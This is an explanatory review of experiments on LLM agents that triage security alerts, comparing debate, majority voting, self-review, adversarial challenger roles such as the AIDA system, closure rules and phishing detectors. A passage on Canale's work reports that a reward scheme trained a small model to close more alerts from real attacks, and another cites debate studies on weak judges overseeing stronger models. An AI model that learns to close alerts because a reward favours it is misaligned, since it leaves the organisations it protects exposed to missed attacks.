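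A pilot study also found that a set procedure can narrow the range of hypotheses a model produces. In *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty gave GPT-4 ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. It covered 10 of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key when it worked freely, but only 3 when it followed prescribed steps. The steps did help it extract more facts, nine instead of six. The pilot used one case and a model that is now very old, so it is mainly of historical interest.

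### Rare attacks, unequal costs and a liar

Xiao and Yu tested their two instructions only on agents that had been given a wrong suggestion. The obvious harmless explanation for an alert is nearly always right, and an instruction to doubt it will sometimes make a model escalate an alert it would otherwise have correctly closed. In Xiao and Yu's other tests, correct suggestions from a user generally improved accuracy, and an instruction to doubt suggestions could reduce that benefit.

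Suppose, to invent an example, that the instruction makes a model catch 30 more of every 100 attack alerts but also escalate another 2% of harmless ones. In a queue of 10,000 alerts with 100 attacks, analysts would check 198 more harmless alerts and find 30 more attacks, or about seven extra checks per attack. If only one alert in 10,000 came from an attack, they would check about 670 more harmless alerts for each additional attack found. At $30 a check, that is about $20,000 per attack, still less than the $30,000 assumed earlier for a missed theft. The extra checks would cost as much as the missed theft if the model escalated another 3% of harmless alerts instead of 2%.

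The experiments also treat all wrong answers as equally bad and give little or no credit for passing a hard case to someone else. Xiao and Yu's accuracy figures count a refusal to choose as a failure, so some of MiniMax's losses may have been refusals. For an alert, a refusal would lead to escalation, which is often the right decision. A model that always names the most likely explanation could do well in all these tests and still close alerts that it should escalate.

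Finally, nobody in these experiments is trying to deceive the model. The number game always gives a true answer, and the simulated organisms respond according to fixed rules. Xiao and Yu's collections contain documents that support a wrong answer, but nobody wrote them to defeat the checks an investigator would make. An intruder can plant evidence to defeat those checks, such as the job record that a careful model would search for.

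## Controlled experiments on debate

When three copies of a model debate an alert for three rounds, they write nine answers. Their verdict may be better than a single copy's because they exchanged arguments, or just because they made nine attempts instead of one. To separate these effects, researchers compare debate with majority voting, in which the model answers the question nine times without seeing its other answers and the most common answer wins. The exchange of arguments helped only if debate does better than this vote.

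### Splitting debate into a vote and an exchange

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran debates among five copies of a small open model and took the most common final answer. They also took a vote before any discussion, so the difference between the first and last votes measured the effect of the debate.

Across seven sets of questions, on subjects from arithmetic to medicine, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72% accuracy with a single answer, 74% after two rounds of debate and 77% with a vote on the initial answers, before any debate. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 62%, 69% and 72% respectively. Debate scored lower than the vote even though it used fifteen answers per question and the vote used five.

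The averages make debate look somewhat worse than it was. Debate beat the vote in 6 of the 14 combinations of model and subject, tied in one and lost in 7. *PACE* (2026), a re-analysis of such experiments, found that debate scored an average of 3.1 points lower than the vote. The gap falls to 1.6 points without one arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99% and debate 76%.

Earlier studies found that debate beat voting. Choi and colleagues think marking errors may explain part of that result, because the software that extracted the final answer from each reply sometimes missed it. On a set of school maths problems, debate scored 75% and voting 67% when marked by the older software. When the agents had to write their final answers in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and voting 94%.

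### Why exchange alone may not help

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. In an invented example, a theft triggers an alert, and three copies of a model try to identify the cause. Each copy draws an answer from its own bag of ten balls, six marked "theft" and four marked "backup", so it is right 60% of the time. Each copy then reads all three answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball to its bag for each one.

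| "Theft" answers out of three | Chance of this happening | Share of "theft" balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| 3 | 21.6% | 9 of 13 (69%) |

The exchange can move the copies towards the truth or away from it, but the average of the shares in the last column, weighted by their chances, is exactly 60%, where the copies started. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a *martingale*, meaning that its expected value after the next step always equals its current value.

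Voting does better because each independent answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so adding answers makes the majority more likely to be right. In this example, a vote of three independent answers is right 64.8% of the time and a vote of nine is right 73.3% of the time. Three copies that debate for three rounds also write nine answers, but their final vote is right only 64.4% of the time. That vote counts only the last three answers, which depend on how many of the first three happened to be right.

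The proof assumes that the copies are alike, that they all read one another (or split into separate groups that do), and that they count answers without weighing the arguments. The last assumption leaves out the main reason for holding a debate, that a good argument should persuade more often than a bad one. Only experiments can show whether the copies do weigh the arguments.

In Choi and colleagues' tests, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly level from round to round on most subjects, as the theory predicts. On some of the others, it fell. Qwen's agents dropped from 49% to 40% on formal logic between the first and fifth rounds, and from 81% alone to 54% after one round of discussion on arithmetic.

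The researchers then prevented any agent that reached the right answer from changing it, while still letting the others learn from that agent. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. Nobody can do this with a live alert, because it requires knowing the answer, but the result shows how much debate could improve if right answers were harder to abandon than wrong ones. Requiring agents to cite a record when they change a verdict is an attempt to get some of that benefit.

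### Nine votes against three debaters

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared debate with voting in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, testing 23 open models on 100 questions in each of four subjects. In the debates, three copies of a model answered over three rounds, which produced nine answers, the same number used in the vote.

| Average accuracy | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
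| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on the last three subjects, but it had no advantage over voting. Debate and voting differed significantly only on common-sense questions, where voting did better.

The discussions helped, since agents corrected a wrong answer about twice as often as they gave up a right one, but voting over the same number of answers did at least as well. Nearly all of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange, so there seems to be little reason to run a long debate.

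Ferreira and colleagues also found that a technical fault can easily decide such a comparison. Some debates exceeded the model's text limit, and the agents returned empty answers. This made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting, but the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers raised the limit. On a set of very hard science questions, a cap on answer length lowered the scores of the independent samples and made debate look 3.2 points better. Without the cap, debate was 0.6 points behind, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

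Debate has scored higher than voting in some tests. *PACE* reports that debate with a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored 1.3 points more than voting for a similar amount of computing, but *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that this lead is within the test's margin of uncertainty. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) reports that a more elaborate debate, with a memory of past experience and estimates of confidence, had higher average accuracy than a vote of nine on all three models tested. More elaborate designs may therefore beat voting, but basic debate has no reliable advantage.

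### Agents that give in, and agents that don't move

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied how exchanging reasoning affects individual agents. Teams of ten copies of a small model answered hard maths and science questions and revised their answers twice. Each copy read the other copies' reasoning in one condition, only its own previous answer in another, and reasoning about unrelated problems in a third. In all three, the team's final answer was the one most copies gave.

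Debate never scored highest. Qwen2.5-7B scored 61% on the science questions with debate, 65% with irrelevant reasoning and 67% when each copy revised its answer alone. The worst case was Ministral-3-8B on maths, which scored 48% when its copies revised alone and 21% when they debated. Agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses.

Debate usually produced more agreement. On the science questions, an average of 90% of Qwen's agents ended on the same answer, compared with 82% when they revised alone, yet the team was right less often. In 86% of cases, an agent's answer matched the most common answer from the previous round. This doesn't prove that agents conformed blindly, because the most common answer is often right and an agent may already have held it. But a security team should not treat agreement after a debate as evidence that a verdict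 is sound. It would be better to record how many agents agreed before they read one another's answers.

The test put debate at a disadvantage. The models were small, and the researchers cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens (roughly a hundred words), which may have removed the persuasive part.

Newer models have almost the opposite problem, in that they rarely change their answers during a debate. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had GPT-5.6 models and two open models discuss 50 opinion questions in groups of two or three. Agents told to be friendly reported strong agreement in at least 71% of their replies, while agents told to be hostile did so in no more than 19%. Yet agents kept their first choice through the whole debate at least 92% of the time.

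Qian then secretly told one agent to oppose whatever its partner had just argued. The partner disagreed much more, but changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates. This suggests that a devil's advocate may have little effect if it only has the investigator's own evidence to work with. However, the opinion questions had no right answer, so there was no mistake to expose, and the study can't show whether the agents were wrong to hold firm.

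A third experiment shows that a willingness to change is no better in itself. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) took 127 questions on which three samples from Llama-3.1-8B had agreed. They asked the model for one reason its answer might be wrong, then asked it to either change or keep the answer. It changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that had been right. Hu and colleagues warn that the wording of the prompt may have caused this. Whatever the cause, an objection that always succeeds can't be used to tell which verdicts are wrong, so anyone who builds a devil's advocate should test it on correct verdicts too.

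### What different models add

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a team of different models should have more to discuss. Ferreira and colleagues found some support for this. When the majority was wrong after the first round, teams of different models overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical copies. This is the most encouraging figure for a security team, because a wrong majority can close the investigation of a real attack.

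Even so, debate in mixed teams was 1.04 points less accurate than a vote. Ferreira and colleagues compared the debates of 80 teams of three models with votes over nine independent answers from the same three models. This result is compatible with the 63.7% figure, which leaves out correct majorities that the discussion overturned. A vote of nine also corrects some of the mistakes of a vote of three without any discussion. Debate did beat voting by 2.8 points on academic questions in teams of five that included the weakest model twice, but that was one favourable result among many comparisons.

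Most of the benefit of mixing models was therefore available by asking them separately. The strength of the members also mattered more than their variety. Teams of three strong models averaged 94%, and teams of three weak ones averaged 76%. Giving copies of one model different personalities usually lowered accuracy, and three nearly identical personalities lowered it the most.

Panels that mix different models may be more useful as judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had panels of models discuss a debate they had read. In panels of identical models, a minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. In mixed panels the pattern was reversed.

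### A judge who lacks the debaters' information

The strongest results for debate come from experiments in which opposing debaters argue before a judge. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, only the debaters had read the story. According to *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), the judge sees only the transcript of the debate and has to choose between two answers to a question about the text. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped weaker judges under these conditions, and that more persuasive debaters helped them further. But when Kenton and colleagues let the judge see everything the debaters saw, also in 2024, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly.

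Much of the benefit probably came from getting evidence to the judge. Debate could help in the same way in an investigation where one agent has read thousands of log entries and the judge sees only a one-page summary. An opponent with access to the same logs could quote a foreign login that the summary left out. If the relevant records are short enough, though, it may be simpler to show them to the judge. Khan's debaters had a complete text that contained the answer, whereas agents in an investigation may not have retrieved the records they need to quote.

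In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a critic can help even when nothing is hidden. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five combinations of models, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers with the critic than when it heard only from the proposer, and it rejected right answers about as often. A security team would want this pattern of fewer bad closures and about the same number of false alarms.

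The critic made no difference in the other two combinations. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a team could test both conditions on old alerts before adding a critic. Later rounds of argument also made no measurable difference, so one critique may be enough.

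Debate may help human judges more than model judges. Carro and colleagues had people read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific developments. The readers' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, whereas hearing from a single expert didn't help. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Attaching an argument for each side to an escalated alert might therefore be worthwhile, since a person will read it.

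A less combative format may work better for weak model judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges were 6.3 points more accurate when two models worked through their disagreement together than when the models debated. Stronger judges were about 3 points less accurate with the collaborative format.

Qian also concludes that debating agents should have different information or tools, not merely different instructions. In one exchange, an agent changed its mind because its partner mentioned a consideration missing from its own reasoning. Qian did not test the proposal. When investigating an alert, one agent might search login records while another searches network traffic.

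### When most samples share the same error

Voting has beaten or matched debate in most of these tests, but that does not make it a good way to decide alerts. Choi and colleagues' proof that voting works assumes that the model is most likely to give the right answer. When the model's most likely answer is a harmless explanation, as in the database alert, the vote will confirm it even if it is wrong.

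Hu and colleagues show how common shared errors can be. Llama-3.1-8B answered 300 questions that required combining facts from several passages, a task closer to an investigation than arithmetic is. Three samples agreed on 127 of the questions, and all three were wrong on 61 of those. Hu and colleagues also ran a debate between two agents on every question, with the same limit on total output.

| Agreement among the three samples | Questions | Debate corrected a wrong vote | Debate spoiled a right vote |
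|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agreed | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| None agreed | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Debate was safest when the samples disagreed completely, but holding it only in those cases would have skipped the 17 of 47 useful corrections that came on questions where the samples had been unanimous. Debating every question would have kept those corrections but turned 18 right answers into wrong ones. Debate also does not reliably correct a team that starts out wrong. In *Remember and Reweight*, when most agents began with a wrong answer to an economics question, three forms of debate all ended below 10% accuracy.

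An invented example shows how this could lower recall. Suppose half of all attack alerts are obvious, and each sample recognises them 90% of the time, while the other half look like backups, and each sample recognises them 30% of the time. A single sample has a recall of 60%. A majority vote of nine samples raises recall to 99.9% on the obvious attacks but lowers it to 10% on the disguised ones, so overall recall drops to 55%.

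The damage would not show up in overall accuracy. If attacks make up 1% of alerts and each sample wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the vote removes nearly all the false alarms and raises accuracy from about 95% to 99.5%. Most experiments on debate and voting, like those on hypothesis testing, count every mistake equally.

A team can keep the independent samples and change the rule for combining them. If one vote for "attack" among the nine were enough to escalate, recall in the example would be 98%, but the system would also escalate 37% of harmless alerts. Both figures assume that the samples err independently, and real samples would share more of their errors. A threshold of two or three votes would fall in between.

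Requiring stricter agreement may help when the evidence is insufficient. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) asked groups of agents questions about a passage, including some that the passage did not answer. Voting worked better overall, but groups that had to reach agreement were better at recognising the unanswerable questions, and groups that needed unanimity were best at this. The equivalent for an alert would be to close it only if every sample independently finds enough evidence of a harmless cause.

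## Tests on security alerts

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that, unlike most of the debate experiments, requires the model to search for its evidence. They used it to compare the five ordinary ways of running an investigation with their own system, which adds a devil's advocate and a judge. Their comparison is the closest so far to a direct test of whether a devil's advocate keeps a model from closing alerts about real attacks.

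### The alerts

The researchers used public recordings of four days of activity on a company network, including a multi-stage attack. They replayed the logs in order through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, whose rules raised alerts. Their test sample has 1,247 of these alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

The model received one alert at a time. It could fetch related alerts, follow a user name or an address through the logs, count events, and look for spikes or rare combinations. By contrast, *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) supplies the relevant network traffic with each of its 135 alert scenarios, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would find the evidence by itself.

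Nearly all the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH came from reconnaissance. The attacker was guessing folder names on a web server in 126 of them and scanning a WordPress site for weaknesses in 94. Three came from a scan for other services and two from an attempt to gain administrator rights. The harmless alerts were mostly successful mailbox logins, routine encrypted connections and generic notices from a network sensor.

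This mix makes the test easier, because two detection rules, both for web requests that the server answered with an error, produced 220 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of attack alerts with no false alarms. Nobody could have written that filter without already knowing which alerts were attacks, and on a busier network plenty of harmless requests end in errors. Still, a system that learned only to take failed web requests seriously could get almost the full score on this test.

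### Five ordinary methods

All five methods ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with the same search tools.

| Method | How it investigates | Attack alerts wrongly closed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each guided by the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-consistency | Three ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
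| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | 115 (51.1%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) |

The simplest method did best, by a statistically significant margin over each of the others. It sent analysts 134 attack alerts and only one harmless alert, but it missed two attacks in five. Its threshold for escalation was too high, and these results suggest that a lower one could have caught many more attacks with few extra false alarms.

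The majority vote missed slightly more attack alerts than a single ReAct investigation. The difference is too small to mean much, but voting clearly didn't help. Escalating every alert that at least one of the five methods escalated would have caught more of the attack alerts, 199 of 225 (a recall of 88.4%). It would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts and required five investigations of every alert.

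### What the model did with an empty search

All five methods tended to close attack alerts after empty searches. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For the direct prompt, the rates were 80.0% and 27.6%. On harmless alerts, an empty result changed the closure rate by at most 2.8 percentage points, because the model closed nearly all of them anyway.

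The effect also built up over an investigation. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty and 11.9% when two did.

These figures are correlations, and some attacks may both leave fewer traces and be harder to judge. But a comparison between methods gives some support to the simpler explanation that retrieving nothing leads to missed attacks. On the 120 attack alerts for which both methods retrieved something, ReAct escalated 79 and the direct prompt escalated 85. ReAct did worse overall largely because it retrieved nothing more often.

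A careful analyst would investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it. None of the five methods consistently did so. On average, they ran between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, and four of the five retrieved fewer records before closing than before escalating.

### Asking the model to check its own work

In both Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, the model reviews its verdict in the same context where it reached it. Tsegai and colleagues compared the verdicts before and after the review.

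| | Wrong verdicts repaired | Right verdicts broken |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 | 79 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 25 | 132 |

Self-Refine mostly changed closures to escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Even so, it caught six fewer attack alerts, because it also changed some correct escalations to closures. Chain-of-Verification instead changed 79 escalations to closures, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

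So a review in the same context doesn't reliably make a model more suspicious or more trusting. A newer model might review its work better, and the study tried only one version of each method. Even so, a team that adds "check your reasoning" to an investigator's instructions should count how many correct verdicts become wrong, as well as how many errors are fixed.

### How AIDA works

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to avoid these faults. Its three model roles and one piece of ordinary code all work from a shared record that they can add to but not edit.

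1. The *Strategist* decides what to look for and can request up to five searches.
2. The *Executor*, which is code, runs each search and retries it if it fails for a temporary reason. It records whether the search returned records, matched nothing or did not run.
3. The Strategist commits to a *thesis*, a proposed verdict that cites particular records. If it has used up its searches, it has to commit at this point.
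4. The *Adversary* reads the thesis and the evidence in a separate context, without the Strategist's reasoning. It can point to a record that contradicts the thesis, name missing evidence that could change it, or agree.
5. The *Judge* reads all of this and either decides or orders another round of searches, up to three rounds in total.

The thesis gives the Adversary a fixed claim to attack. The Judge also applies a stricter standard for closing alerts than an ordinary investigator would. It may close an alert if the evidence positively explains the activity as harmless, or if the investigation was thorough and the alert shows no sign of an attacker's tools or behaviour. A lack of other suspicious events is not enough.

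In one alert, a user had logged in to her mailbox seven times in three minutes from an address inside the company. The Strategist was 95% confident that this was an attack, because the logins came too quickly for a person. The Adversary replied that none of the logins had failed or come from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same trace. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

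On the 1,247 alerts, AIDA wrongly closed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, a false-negative rate of 3.1%, and raised 12 false alarms. It escalated 23 of the 26 attack alerts that all five ordinary methods had missed. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with the 18.0% that a perfect investigator would have sent. It cost about as much per alert as the most expensive ordinary method.

### Which part reduced the misses

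The details of the experiment suggest that the result came from something other than the Adversary and the Judge. The Judge overturned the Strategist's thesis on 31 alerts. Like the mailbox alert, all 31 were harmless alerts that the Strategist had wanted to escalate.

| | Attack alerts escalated, of 225 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist's thesis | 218 | 43 |
| Judge's verdict | 218 | 12 |

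The Strategist had therefore reached a recall of 96.9% before the Adversary challenged it. The challenge and the judgment removed almost three-quarters of the false alarms but did not improve recall. All of these investigations ended in the first round, so no objection from the Adversary led to another search.

An ablation on 300 of the alerts, including 54 attack alerts, agrees with this.

| Version | Attack alerts missed, of 54 | Recall | False alarms |
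|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 0.926 | 5 |
| Strategist and Adversary, who decides | 3 | 0.944 | 9 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 0.963 | 4 |
| Full system | 4 | 0.926 | 1 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system. The researchers compared the versions by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Only the version without the Judge, in which the Adversary made the final decision, differed significantly from the full system, and it escalated too many alerts. The Adversary's contribution was not statistically significant, although 54 attack alerts are too few to rule out a small benefit.

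A reasonable defence of the challenger is that, without it to catch false alarms, a Strategist that escalates this readily might raise too many to be usable. The Strategist wrongly escalated 4.2% of harmless alerts and the full system 1.2%. In a queue of 10,000 alerts with only one from an attack, those rates would produce about 420 and 120 false alarms. A challenger can therefore make a low escalation threshold practical, which is valuable, but this is a different benefit from finding attacks that the investigator had dismissed.

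Several parts of the Strategist's instructions may explain why it did so much better than the five ordinary methods on the same model.

AIDA is instructed to treat an empty search as a gap in the evidence, not as a sign that the alert is harmless, and to try other search terms, time windows and identifiers. This seems to have worked, since only 10 of its 225 attack investigations had a search that returned nothing, compared with 97 to 208 for the other methods. Four of those ten ended in wrong closures, so empty results were still a warning sign. The low count is partly because AIDA escalated sooner, which left fewer chances for a search to return nothing. It ran an average of 2.3 searches before an escalation and 4.8 before a closure.

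It also has a higher standard for closing. The Strategist is told that closing is the higher-stakes decision and that a missed attack is much worse than a needless escalation. None of the ordinary methods had this standard. The direct prompt rarely raised a false alarm, so the higher standard alone could have led to many more attacks being caught.

The third explanation is that the instructions were fitted to alerts like those in the test. The researchers adjusted them on 170 other alerts, which were not in the test but came from the same four days of the same attack on the same network. The finished instructions include a note that the content of a scan alert may be the only evidence available, and a recommendation to escalate when it shows signs of an attacker's tools. That is good advice in general, but it also comes close to describing the 220 reconnaissance alerts.

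The ablation can't separate these explanations because it removed roles but left the Strategist's instructions in place. A test that could would add those instructions to the direct prompt one at a time. Running the Strategist alone is already close to that test, since it is a single agent and uses only about a third more text per alert than the direct prompt. A team with limited resources should probably rewrite its investigator's instructions first, and add a challenger if false alarms become a problem.

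### A second network and other models

Tsegai and colleagues tested the same instructions on a second scenario, which is the best answer to the worry about tuning. It lasted five days and included password cracking, remote control of a server and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones. The instructions were therefore useful beyond the network they were tuned on. But with only 20 attack alerts, the true recall could be anywhere from about 76% to 99%, and without results for the ordinary methods, it is unclear how hard this scenario was.

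The Judge again corrected only wrong escalations, this time of seven mailbox logins. In the one missed attack, the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once while sweeping many addresses, and found only the original alert. A search for the attacker's other requests would have exposed the sweep. The Adversary was supposed to notice this gap but did not, and it agreed with the Strategist and the Judge to close the alert.

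The results also depended heavily on the model. The researchers ran the full system with five open-weight models on the 300 alerts from the ablation.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.926 | 0.980 |
| Gemma4 31B | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.759 | 0.578 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.611 | 0.868 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | 0.104 |

Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 despite being one of the two smallest models. With extra rounds of investigation, GPT-OSS 120B corrected seven wrong theses and changed no correct ones to wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B made 18 corrections but introduced 33 new mistakes. Including a judge in the protocol doesn't prevent such mistakes when the model can't perform that role.

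The results above have several limits. Both scenarios come from one family of recordings. Most attack alerts in the larger one came from scans, which set off so many alerts that wrongly closing one matters less. AIDA closed one of the two alerts about administrator rights, which are far more serious. Three of its seven misses had log lines that differed from harmless ones only in times and process numbers, so no argument about the line itself could have settled them. Nobody in these scenarios planted evidence to mislead the investigator.

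### More evidence without a challenger

Another experiment supports the view that good evidence gathering can prevent wrong closures without an opponent. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, gave four models a summary of the network traffic and an invented alert whose only text was "Suspicious behaviour". In one version, the model gave a verdict straight away. In another, it chose searches in one call, summarised the results in a second and gave a verdict in a third.

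During a real attack on a web server, the models never identified the attack from the summary alone. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5-mini were almost always uncertain, while Gemma 3 called the activity harmless every time. With the searches, the four models identified the attack in 81% to 100% of runs and called it harmless in at most 4%.

The experiment doesn't show how often the method would work on other attacks. It has only two cases, one period with an attack and one without, which each model investigated 100 times. The instructions also told the models to look for repeated login failures, and the attack involved 286 of them against one account. GPT-5-mini was right about the attack in every run but called the harmless period uncertain in all 100 runs, so it would save analysts no work.

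Phishing, in which a fake website or message tricks people into giving up passwords, shows a similar trade-off. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) describes a system that gathers evidence about suspicious web addresses. In the paper's tests, a model that judged each page from a single prompt was usually right when it raised an alarm but missed many phishing pages. An agent that always used its tools in the same order caught more of them, but its overall accuracy was much lower because it reacted to weak evidence. Gathering more evidence helps only if the investigator can also recognise when that evidence is weak.

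### A closure rule in place of an argument

Canale tested a cheaper safeguard in a simulated company, using fixed code to limit which alerts a model may close. Over a day and a half of simulated activity, the detection software found 39 attacks. In the table, an attack is lost if the model closed every alert about it.

| Investigator | Attacks lost, of 39 | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 32.7 |
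| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, one reading of the alert | 17 | 2.7 |
| The same, with the closure rule | 11 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4, one reading of the alert | 12 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4, with tools to investigate | 9 | 9.3 |

The rule let the model close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the detection software's own risk score was below 0.9. This caught about a third of the missed attacks but added 4.6 false alarms a day. Letting the stronger model investigate caught three more attacks and added six false alarms a day. These differences are only rough guides because they are based on 39 attacks.

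The rule worked better as part of a complete system with improved detection, in which high-risk alerts went straight to analysts, bypassing the model. In three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, but it lost four attacks in three further periods. Much of this success came from the detection software, which tended to raise several alerts about each attack, so one wrong closure rarely hid an attack completely.

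Canale also shows how easily training can set the wrong standard for closing alerts. In training, a small model earned 1 point for closing a harmless alert and nothing for sending it to review. It earned half a point for sending an attack to review and lost 1 point for closing it. Under this scheme, closing an alert scores higher on average than sending it to review whenever the probability of attack is below 40%. In the earlier example of a $30 check and a $30,000 theft, the limit was 0.1%. Before training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from unfamiliar kinds of attack. After training, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them across all six runs. The scoring scheme is a plausible cause of the increase, but the experiment could not confirm it, and making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger gave mixed results.

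### Scoring the investigation as well as the verdict

Most of these tests score only the verdict, which a model can get right by guessing from the type of alert. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure whether the model actually investigated. Its team at Amazon Web Services made 794 cases by re-creating 129 patterns from past incidents, with variations, in real cloud accounts. Security engineers listed the facts that a thorough investigation of each case should uncover.

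A fact counts as a *novel finding* if it was missing from the alert, is evidence for or against an attack, and took a search to discover. If an alert reports stolen credentials, repeating that doesn't count, but discovering which files the thief opened does. The scoring assumes that no attack took place unless the agent supplies evidence of one. This is a good way to grade claims that an attack took place, but it would be a bad rule for closing alerts, because an agent that found nothing could close them all.

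The team's own agent detected 461 of the 475 attacks (97.1%) and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases. It found an average of 5.67 novel facts per attack. Its reported coverage of the novel facts on the engineers' lists is 41.9%, which looks too high because it matches the agent's coverage on the best of the four attack types. Coverage on the other three was between 18% and 36%, so the average across all four would be about 34% if every case counted equally.

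On either figure, the agent reached the right verdict on nearly every attack but missed more than half of the facts it could have found. That may be enough for triage, since one solid sign of an attack justifies escalating. It is less reassuring when the agent closes an alert, because the decisive fact may be among those it missed. SIR-Bench tested one agent and did not compare it with another design, so it provides no evidence about challengers. But adding its scoring to a test of AIDA would be useful, because it could show whether an objection ever leads to a new fact.

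Written justifications need similar scrutiny. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), which evaluates reports from security operations centres, faults reports that close an alert with a general statement such as "this poses no issue" and no concrete account of the system involved. A reviewer could apply the same test when a model closes an alert.

### Debate on phishing and insider threats

Debate has a longer record on phishing than on alerts. In *PhishDebate* (Li, Manickam and colleagues, 2025), four agents examined different parts of a website: its address, code, visible text and use of brand names. The agents read one another's findings and could revise their conclusions, and then a judge decided whether the site was phishing. The test below used GPT-4o mini on 500 phishing and 500 legitimate sites.

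| Method | Phishing sites missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, direct answer | 13 | 317 |
| One agent, step-by-step reasoning | 33 | 60 |
| Debate | 10 | 51 |

As with AIDA, the large improvement over a direct answer was a reduction in false alarms. Step-by-step reasoning achieved most of that reduction without a debate. Its 33 misses overstate its failures, because 16 were sites that the model had called "uncertain", which an investigator could have passed to a person. The single agent also worked without the page's code, and the test included no comparison with a majority vote, so something other than the exchange of arguments may explain the debate's advantage.

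Dividing up the evidence may have mattered more. When the researchers removed the agent that read the web address, the average number of missed sites rose from 8 to 24 across two sets of 500. In one case, the agents reading the code and the text saw only an ordinary error page and judged it legitimate. They changed their verdicts after the others pointed out that the address imitated a bank's name. This fits Qian's proposal to give debaters different information.

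Nguyen, Childress and Yin (2025), in *Debate-Driven Multi-Agent LLMs for Phishing Email Detection*, report accuracy of 98% to 99% for two debaters and a judge. Debates between different models did about a percentage point better than debates between copies of one model. Nguyen et al. did not test a single model on the same emails, so their results can't show whether debate helped.

*Audit-LLM* (2024) is more useful because it includes an ablation. It uses GPT-3.5, which is now very old, to look for employees who misuse their access. The model sometimes found a malicious download and still concluded that the logs were harmless, which is a clear case of underweighted evidence. *Audit-LLM* added a debate in which two agents examine each other's reasoning to catch such contradictions.

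| Version | Recall on three datasets | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.8%, 95.6%, 92.7% | 3.7%, 3.9%, 6.7% |
| Without the debate | 93.5%, 94.1%, 92.4% | 6.9%, 5.4%, 7.2% |
| Without step-by-step subtasks | 71.2%, 68.2%, 63.4% | 29.2%, 31.6%, 38.1% |

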